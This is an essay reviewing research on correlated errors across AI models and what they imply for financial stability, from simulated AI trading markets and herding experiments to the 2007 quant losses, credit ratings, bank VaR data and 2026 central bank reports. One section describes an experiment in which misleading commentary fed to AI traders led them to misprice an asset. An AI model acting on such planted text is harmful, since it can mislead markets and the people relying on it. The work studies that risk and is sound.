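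The residuals after removing the response to the gap weren't necessarily errors, either. If two good models both react sensibly to the same analyst's view, their residuals will correlate. As with question difficulty, the size of the correlation depends on what the researcher counts as a legitimate reason to agree.

The evidence on providers is weaker still. The appendix lists eight models, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, although the experiment used seven. Whichever model it omitted, only three of the 21 pairs can have shared a provider. Kim and colleagues had thousands of pairs and did find an effect: models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on HuggingFace. An experiment with only three same-provider pairs could easily miss an effect of that size.

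Their results support Ross and colleagues' conclusion that more capable models agree more, but only partly support the conclusion that capability matters more than a shared provider. On Helm, a one standard deviation increase in both models' accuracy was associated with about 13 points more agreement, far more than the effect of a shared company. On HuggingFace, it was associated with 5 points more, slightly less than the effect of a shared company.

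*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which ten copies of a small Llama model bet on the answers to factual questions. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Across four model families, the correlation averaged 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Switching models can therefore make errors much less correlated, even if choosing one from a different company adds little.

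Begin and colleagues also offer a partial explanation for why models resemble each other. They compared versions of the same model before and after preference training, which teaches a model to give the kind of answer people prefer. The training raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in a pair with 8 billion parameters, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger pair. Both versions answered the same kind of questions, so this is stronger evidence of cause than a comparison of leaderboards. But the models were small or old by current standards, and the questions came from a test of common misconceptions, which may make errors look more correlated than usual.

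### When AI traders read the same commentary

Correlation isn't harmful in itself. Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders used a language model and the rest traded at random. As the share of AI traders rose, the price followed the true value more closely, because the AI traders all bought when the price was below the true value and sold when it was above.

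In a market made up entirely of AI traders, the more capable model priced less accurately. The average pricing error was 2.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with about 1.3 with the less capable Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Sonnet traded more cautiously, so it corrected pricing errors more slowly.

The researchers then gave every AI trader eight pieces of commentary in each round, all claiming that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. The benefit of AI trading disappeared, and when all traders were AI, pricing error reached five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. Every order the models placed had moved the price towards the true value when the commentary was harmless, but only 68% of Gemini's orders and 42% of Sonnet's did so when it was misleading.

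This shows that false information can make a whole market of AI traders misprice an asset, but not that they would have acted on it without being told to. The commentary told them to trade on the lower estimate. If they had all obeyed, the price would have settled roughly a quarter too low, so the instruction accounts for much of the error. The result also does not depend on the traders sharing a model. Each simulated market contained only one model, but three different models all went wrong, and a mixture of them reading the same text would probably have done so too. The market also had no risk limits that force traders to sell, so the experiment leaves out the central part of the VaR loop.

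### Following others or following a signal

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff study, seems to support the opposite conclusion. It repeated a 2009 experiment in which 32 finance professionals traded an asset worth either 0 or 100, but replaced the professionals with four language models. Each trader could see the price and earlier trades, and received a private signal that was right 70% of the time. The language models followed their own signals in 61–97% of decisions, depending on the version of the game, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. The models traded the same way regardless of their signal in only 0–9% of decisions, and those trades went against the crowd.

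One reason is that several of the models made the same mistake of ignoring earlier trades. In an example from the later version of the study by Hansen and Lee (2026), four of six earlier traders had bought, one had sold, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 30 based on a bad signal, and sold. Given the earlier trades, the asset was worth 83 even with a bad signal, so the right decision was to buy. Both Claude models ignored the trading history in about 99% of their explanations, while Llama 3 did so in about 4%.

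The models' tendency to avoid following others may not last once firms tune models for profit. In the version of the game where following the crowd can be profitable, the models did so in 47% of decisions after Hansen and Lee told them when it would be profitable.

Hansen and Lee's disagreement with Ross and colleagues is mostly about definitions. Hansen and Lee tested whether AI agents ignore their own information to copy others, and explicitly excluded the risk that many firms use the same model. Each agent received a separately drawn signal, so following it kept the agents from trading together. If one model or news feed supplied every agent's signal, following it would make them trade together. Gensler and Bailey's prediction of herding covers both imitation and shared sources, and Hansen and Lee's study is reassuring only about imitation.

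A variation on the experiment gives an example of correlated failure. Hansen and Lee changed the signal colours so that red meant good news and green meant bad. Claude 3.5 then traded the wrong way every time, while the newer Claude 3.7 behaved much as before. If every trader had used Claude 3.5, all of them would have bought on bad news. Using several models, even from one company, would have limited the damage.

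### Making AI advice less synchronised

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, October 2026) uses a simulation to test what might stop AI financial advisers from selling together. In the simulation, foundation models supply forecasts for many clients, and automatic rules cut a client's shareholdings when volatility or losses pass a limit. Kohli based the market on the returns of 20 large US companies and set the correlation between providers' forecasts at 0.48, using the result from Ross and colleagues.

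When AI advisers managed 5% of the market and one provider served about 80% of clients, the advisers' trades alone pushed the market down by at least 1.4% in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The table shows how much each remedy changed that loss compared with matching simulations without it.

| Remedy | Change in the loss |
|---|---|
| Spread clients equally over ten providers | About 0% |
| Add random noise to each adviser's forecasts | 0% to +12% |
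| Spread each trade over five days | −24% |
| Cap trading on days when advisers trade heavily | −35% |
| Vary the settings of the risk rules | −52% |
| Combine the last three | −63% |

Adding forecast providers made no difference because their forecasts mostly led clients to swap one share for another. Market-wide selling came from the risk rules, which set off the VaR loop regardless of the forecasts. Varying the rules helped because clients no longer reached their limits at the same time. Varying the settings worked better for limits on volatility, while slower trading worked better for rules triggered by losses.

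Diversifying providers helped when false information reached only one of them. A false pessimistic signal lowered the market by about 1.05% when it affected the dominant provider, but by 0.19% when it affected one of ten equal providers. When the signal reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% whether one provider dominated or all ten were equal. This is consistent with the effect of misleading commentary in the experiment by Ross and colleagues. Combining the three successful remedies reduced the fall to 0.64%.

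The advisers in Kohli's simulation follow fixed equations and aren't language models. Their forecasts only adjust a long-term plan for each client, so the simulation largely rules out a panic in which a shared model advises everyone to sell all their shares. The finding that providers don't matter for market-wide selling depends partly on this design choice. The remedies that worked are less sensitive to it because they change how advisers trade, but they may be far from current practice. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) rated academic designs for trading with language models and found that none included the controls it checked for, which market rules require.

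## What markets and deployed AI systems have shown

In Kohli's simulation, AI advisers sold at the same time because their risk rules were similar, regardless of their forecasts. Something similar seems to have happened to real investment funds in August 2007.

### The quantitative funds of August 2007

Hedge funds that chose shares with computer models were hit hardest. Most were market-neutral: they bought some shares and bet against an equal value of others, so a rise or fall in the whole market should hardly have affected them. Some of the most consistently profitable funds reportedly lost between 5% and 30% in the first half of August.

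Fund managers don't disclose their positions, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, built a simple stand-in. Each day, their simulated strategy buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better. Share i's weight on day t is:

w(i, t) = −[R(i, t−1) − R(m, t−1)] / N

Here R(i, t−1) is the share's return on the previous day and R(m, t−1) is the average return of all N shares. The strategy makes money when the previous day's moves partly reverse. Khandani and Lo ran it on US shares from 1995 onwards. They ignored trading costs because they wanted to gauge what such funds were going through, not to design a fund that anyone could run.

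| August 2007 | Simulated strategy | S&P 500 share index |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +0.04% |

The strategy lost 6.85% in three days, or 7.6 standard deviations based on the previous year's volatility, and the losses began while the overall market was rising. It recovered most of the money on Friday and ended the week down 0.43%, which is not unusual.

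Khandani and Lo blame forced selling mainly because prices rebounded. If bad news about the companies had moved the prices, they would probably have stayed at their new levels. When a large fund has to close a portfolio like this one quickly, it sells the shares it owns and buys back the ones it bet against, so recent losers keep falling and recent winners keep rising. Every fund with a similar portfolio then loses on both sets of shares. Once the selling stops, prices drift back.

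Khandani and Lo suggest that the losses at quantitative stock funds in August 2007 began when at least one large fund or bank trading desk quickly closed out its positions, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage-related investments. As losses mounted, other funds cut their own positions, which deepened the losses and caused those funds to miss part of the recovery on Friday, August 10.

Borrowing made this more dangerous. The simulated strategy earned an average of 0.57% a day in 1998 but only 0.13% in 2007, as more money went into the same opportunities. To match its old returns, a fund would have needed more than four times the exposure per dollar of its own capital. At four times the exposure, a three-day loss of 6.85% becomes about 27%. The same strategy showed no sign of stress in August 1998, when Russia's default hit other kinds of hedge fund, so Khandani and Lo infer that it became crowded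 between then and 2007.

Khandani and Lo had no access to any fund's books, and they call their explanation tentative. Their simulation shows that somebody was probably selling a portfolio that overlapped with the simulated one. It can't show how much the funds' models had in common, and Khandani and Lo doubt that any particular algorithm broke down.

Khandani and Lo (2011), in a sequel also called *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, used transactions data to revise the timing of the sell-off. Funds had been cutting positions throughout July, and the paper's simulations suggest that a sustained sell-off began when the market opened on Monday 6 August and ended at 1 p.m. that day. From Wednesday, firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell temporarily withdrew some of their capital. With less capital available to correct prices, the worst losses could have come after the main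 sell-off had finished.

The episode supports part of Gensler's worry, because secretive, competing firms that built their own models seem to have ended up with much the same positions. But it is better evidence that shared holdings are dangerous than that shared errors are, since the funds would still have lost money even if their models had been right about every share.

### Credit ratings before 2008

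Credit ratings are a closer example of many users sharing one supplier's error. Before 2008, investors worldwide relied on three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, to judge securities backed by American mortgages, because few investors could examine thousands of loans themselves. The agencies' models underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, and therefore how many borrowers would default together. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

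Having three rating agencies did little to help, because all three made much the same mistake about house prices. Regulation also tied firms to the ratings. Banks could hold less capital against highly rated securities, and some funds could hold only those securities, so a downgrade could force many owners to sell at once.

The harm was very large, but it is hard to say how much of it came from the models. The companies issuing the securities paid for the ratings, which would have given the agencies a reason to be generous even if their methods had differed. Many banks had also borrowed too much and for too short a time. Foundation models are also used differently from ratings, because every investor receives the same published rating, while deployers put different questions to a foundation model. A lender's chatbot and an insurer's fraud detector can run on the same model and have few errors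 in common.

### A search for herding at the banks

If sharing a risk model were enough to make firms sell together, the effect should have appeared first at large banks. By 2001, 98% of the banks and securities houses in the Basel Committee's annual sample reported VaR. Jorion (2007), in *Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk*, looked for the effect in 11 US banks that accounted for more than 90% of the market-risk capital required of US bank groups. This required capital depends on VaR, so it should have risen and fallen together across the banks if they held similar positions.

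Between 1998 and 2003, changes in the banks' requirements were almost uncorrelated, with an average correlation of −0.03 between pairs of banks. Only one of the 55 pairs had a statistically significant correlation, when chance alone would produce about three. The average of the 11 banks' quarterly changes had a standard deviation of 7.8%. It would have been 10.2% if the changes had been independent and 29.9% if they had been perfectly correlated. In the third quarter of 1998, which included the Russian crisis, the total requirement rose by only 4.5%. Jorion's working-paper version, *Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk*, also reports low correlations in trading revenues and concludes that they don't support the concern about systemic risk.

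These data are good at detecting banks that hold similar positions for months, but much worse at detecting a selling loop that lasts a few days. In the example of the ten banks, VaR doubles, then returns to its old level once each bank has sold half its holding. The capital requirement uses a 60-day average of VaR, which would rise by only 3.3% if the banks took two days to sell. The small rise in 1998 is therefore about as consistent with a selling loop as with no loop. Jorion concedes that volatility may have risen while banks cut their positions.

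Trading revenues have a different weakness. They include fees and interest as well as gains and losses on positions, so they measure a bank's exposures only indirectly, as O'Brien and Berkowitz, two economists who study banks' trading risk, point out. In an earlier study, which Jorion cites, they found an average correlation of 0.17 between banks' daily revenues in 1998–2000, and about twice that when revenues were measured over five days. Joint losses that build up over several days would produce that pattern, but so would many other things.

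The capital rule may also have put little pressure on these banks. Market risk made up only about 2% of a large bank's total capital requirement, and banks tended to overstate their VaR, so few were probably close to a regulatory limit. The sample excludes hedge funds, which took the losses in 2007.

Still, Jorion's result counts against the simplest version of the argument, that shared risk models make firms' risks move together. The 11 banks calculated VaR under the same rules for more than five years, but their measured risks didn't move together. Apparently the banks, unlike the funds of 2007, didn't share positions.

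### Commercial AI systems that fail on the same cases

The early evidence on deployed AI systems comes from *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), by Toups, Bommasani and colleagues. They compared the outputs of competing commercial systems on 11 datasets of text, speech and images, and counted the cases that every system got wrong. These cases were more common than they would be if the systems failed independently. When one company improved its system, the gains were mostly on cases that a competitor's system already handled correctly, so the cases that every system got wrong usually stayed that way.

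The systems date from 2020–2022, before most companies built products on large language models, so the study's results are weak evidence of error rates today. The study also can't separate errors caused by shared flaws from errors on hard cases, a problem that Jo and colleagues later raised about similar comparisons. The researchers used test datasets, so the study doesn't show that anyone went to three companies and got a wrong answer from each. Records of real job applicants, like the vendor's data that Bommasani, Bana and colleagues analysed in 2026, come closer to showing harm.

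### Are investors' portfolios becoming more alike?

Meng and Chen looked for the financial version of the effect in the quarterly reports that large US investment managers file with the SEC. Their main comparison covers managers with at least $500 million, from 2013 to 2022. They compared portfolios using cosine similarity, which is 0 if two portfolios have no holdings in common and 1 if they have the same holdings in the same proportions.

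Average similarity rose from 0.089 before late 2016 to 0.100 afterwards. The overlap between managers' ten largest holdings rose from 38% to 52%. Similarity reached 0.131 in mid-2020, during the COVID-19 crisis.

The filings don't record whether a manager uses AI, so Meng and Chen inferred it in several ways. For the comparison above, they treated every quarter from the end of 2016 as the AI period, because asset managers were starting to use deep learning around then. They also counted SEC filings that mention "artificial intelligence", which rose from 196 in 2013 to 3,753 in 2018. The yearly count had a correlation of 0.55 with portfolio similarity, but any two things that grew over the decade would be correlated.

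Rising share prices alone could have made portfolios more alike. Suppose two managers each hold ten stocks in equal amounts, with only one in common. If the price of that stock doubles and neither manager trades, the similarity of their portfolios rises from 0.10 to 0.31. The largest US technology companies, which many managers own, grew greatly over this period, as did index funds.

To get closer to a causal estimate, Meng and Chen measured how much of each manager's portfolio before 2016 was in the 50 most widely held securities. They treated this as a sign that the manager was receptive to technology, and combined it with the later convergence of all the other managers. But a manager who holds many popular securities will come to resemble other managers whenever those securities do well, with or without AI. Meng and Chen recognise this problem and controlled for index investing and for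 holdings of the largest companies. They still found the pattern among managers with no index investments. They call the result "suggestive causal evidence", which seems fair, though the measure of receptiveness is still a weak point.

Their headline estimate, that AI makes losses in a crisis 18–54% larger, comes from a formula rather than from measurements of an actual crisis. They put estimates of AI adoption, signal correlation and feedback into their formula for r, got a value between 0.15 and 0.35, and calculated the amplification as 1/(1 − r). They took the adoption figure, 70%, from the same convergence in portfolios that AI is supposed to explain.

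Meng and Chen also mention two real episodes. Japan's Nikkei index fell 12.4% in one day in August 2024, and shares in the ride-hailing company Lyft jumped 67% after a typographical error. Correlated algorithms might cause events like these, but Meng and Chen had no data on who traded within the day, and the minute-by-minute figures in their crash analysis come from their own model.

### How much UK finance depends on outside AI

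The most detailed recent figures on dependence come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the Bank of England's fourth survey on the subject with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). They show that dependence changed quickly, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026).

| AI systems that come from third parties | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
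|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported systems | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Share of high-materiality systems | – | 35% | 53% |

High-materiality systems, the ones that matter most to a firm, make up only about 7% of all reported systems, so those that are also supplied from outside are roughly 4% of the total. Dependence on outside suppliers is a high or severe concern for 40% of respondents now, and 63% expect it to be one within three years.

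A third-party share doesn't show whether firms use the same third party. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article based on a Financial Times report, states that three suppliers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. It adds that only about 100 firms completed the whole survey and that they supplied the data themselves.

These figures measure exposure to a shared outage. If two banks run different AI models on the same cloud service, an outage there stops both, but while the service works, the models may make quite different mistakes. If instead each bank runs the same freely available model on its own computers, one outage can't stop both, but they may misjudge the same borrowers, and a count of suppliers might miss the connection.

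In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused a shared outage, crashing about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines at banks. That wasn't an AI failure, but an AI supplier could cause a similar one. Shared errors are harder to observe than outages, and many firms are badly placed to look for them. Wraight reports that only 24% of respondents claim deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for systems they built themselves. 81% rely on suppliers' assurances and contracts.

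The survey also helps explain why nobody has yet seen a market crash caused by similar AI traders. AI adoption among UK financial firms has reached 86%, but its use in autonomous trading remains limited (Jakubowski, 2026, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*). 凤凰网 reports that 80% of firms have deployed AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence, but only 2% give them much autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expect agents to execute trades within a year. The lack of a crash so far is therefore weak evidence that AI trading would be safe on a large scale. Requiring human approval may not keep firms' trades independent if the people approving them all read similar AI analysis first.

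### What the central banks concluded in November 2026

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, concludes that advances in AI are making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. It adds that common technologies and providers are deepening connections across the financial system. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee also warned that many AI agents responding to similar information could amplify volatility and shortages of cash, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). This warning is close to Gensler's and also concerns anticipated harm.

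According to the Bank of England, joint selling by hedge funds has already happened. Many of these funds use borrowed money to pursue similar strategies in several countries' government bonds, and the Bank's market contacts suggest that their selling helped push up French bond yields. The effects on other markets, including UK government bonds, were limited. This repeats the pattern of August 2007 in a different market, and there is no suggestion that AI was responsible.

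The European Central Bank (ECB) reached a similar view of suppliers. In the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), Vice-President Boris Vujčić writes that heavy reliance on a few third-party providers adds to operational risk. A special feature in the same review, Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026), goes further. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), it finds that a common technology could expose institutions to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks. This is easy to accept for outages and cyberattacks but less certain for errors, since a flaw that ruins credit scores may not affect fraud detection. Both central banks also worry about the debts and share prices of AI companies, but an investment bust could happen even if every bank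 used a different model.

The UK has begun to regulate suppliers through its critical third parties regime, which took effect in January 2025. It applies to companies whose services the financial system depends on, once the Treasury designates them. Wraight reports that the Treasury has designated four: the UK or European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA were due to start overseeing them on 13 July 2026. Banks and other regulated firms remain responsible for checking their own suppliers and planning for failures.

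OpenAI and Anthropic aren't on the list, although many firms reach their models through the cloud companies that are. The oversight covers the resilience of the suppliers' services, so it addresses outages far more directly than errors. A cloud company could keep a model running without interruption while every bank using it misjudged the same loans.
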